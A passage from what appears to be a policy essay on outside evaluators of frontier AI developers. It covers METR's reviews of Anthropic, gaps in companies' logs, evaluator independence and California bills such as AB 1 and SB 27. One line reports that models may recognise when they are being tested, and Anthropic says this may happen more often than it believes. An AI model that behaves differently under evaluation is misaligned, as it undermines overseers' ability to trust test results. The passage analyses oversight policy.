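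Evaluators also need to know that the records are complete. The first search missed the fourth break-in because Anthropic had left out a set of transcripts, apparently by mistake. A dishonest company could leave out a set on purpose or switch off logging before a risky test. Evaluators could look for such gaps by comparing the computing power a company used with the activity in its logs, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's uranium stock with its accounts. The monthly figures that SB 27 would require could help.

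### What evaluators can't measure

An inspector can weigh the particles in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but evaluators have no instrument that measures the risk from an AI model, and experts don't agree on what one should measure. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's data, METR disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed a threshold the company had defined.

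A regulator therefore can't copy the most successful part of Surat's emissions market, the automatic fines based on emissions readings. It could still automatically penalize breaches that are easy to establish, such as a late incident report, a deleted log or a refusal to let an evaluator in. Computing power is measurable too, and SB 27 would let the state limit it. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since a company might do something reckless with a small share of its computers.

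Models also change much faster than factories. METR's October review came out 14 weeks after the date that Anthropic's report covered, and by then Anthropic had released at least one new model. If a company starts using a new model every eight weeks and publishes a risk report every six months, about three models will come into use between reports. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that reports may need to become more frequent if progress accelerates. An embedded team could examine each model before it comes into use, if the company waits for the team to finish.

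Models may also recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic says in its report's limitations that they may do so more often than it believes.

Finally, the evidence from an AI audit is very valuable to competitors. A sawmill learns little from the particle readings taken at a rival's chimney, but details of how a leading AI company trains its models could save another developer months of work. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to keep the most informative evidence secret, but this secrecy also makes it hard for the public to tell when they are hiding something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the redactions were necessary.

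### Capture, cost, security and competition

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to see things as the company does. Gyges doubts that METR was independent of Anthropic to begin with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

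METR's reviews are some evidence against this, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. But it has not yet had to announce that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to use, which a dependent evaluator would find much harder than criticising an argument whose conclusion it shares. Gyges's most serious objection is therefore that a company can revoke an evaluator's access. Like the auditors in Gujarat, an evaluator that can lose access has a reason to soften bad news, even if the company doesn't pay it.

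A law could remove most of this pressure. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, and its Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Anthropic's June framework suggests that an agency rate evaluators on how rigorous their work is and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to wait before they take a job at a company they have audited, and company staff to wait before they audit a former employer. Rotating evaluators between companies, as is done with inspectors at nuclear plants, would help too, though each newcomer would need time to learn how a company works.

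The salaries are affordable, but qualified people are scarce because evaluators need to understand the most advanced models, and the companies they evaluate want to hire the same experts. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems is how to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality. If legislators require a full team at every developer before that problem is solved, many of the evaluators may be inexperienced, and they would be more likely to miss signs like those at Davis-Besse.

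Each evaluator is also one more person who could leak a company's secrets or be hacked. An evaluator who worked for two competitors might accidentally pass information between them. But a large developer already trusts many employees with its secrets, and six outsiders who use company computers in company offices add little to that risk. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect sensitive access in proportion to its value and forbid them to copy or keep confidential information.

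If evaluators can't keep copies, they may be unable to prove later what they saw, and a company could dispute their account. Legislators could extend SB 53's five-year retention rule for unredacted documents to everything an evaluator has examined.

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects the largest companies, which can pay for compliance more easily than their challengers. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 place meaningful restrictions only on frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His argument is convincing for a small start-up, which would not have to admit evaluators, but less so for a company just above AB 1's threshold. A team of evaluators costing $3 million would take 3 percent of a $100 million research budget, but only 0.03 percent of a $10 billion one.

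The state could reduce this burden by sending one or two evaluators to a smaller developer, or by raising the threshold. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would exempt some of the smaller competitors that AB 1 would cover, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic proposed outside evaluation to hold them back.
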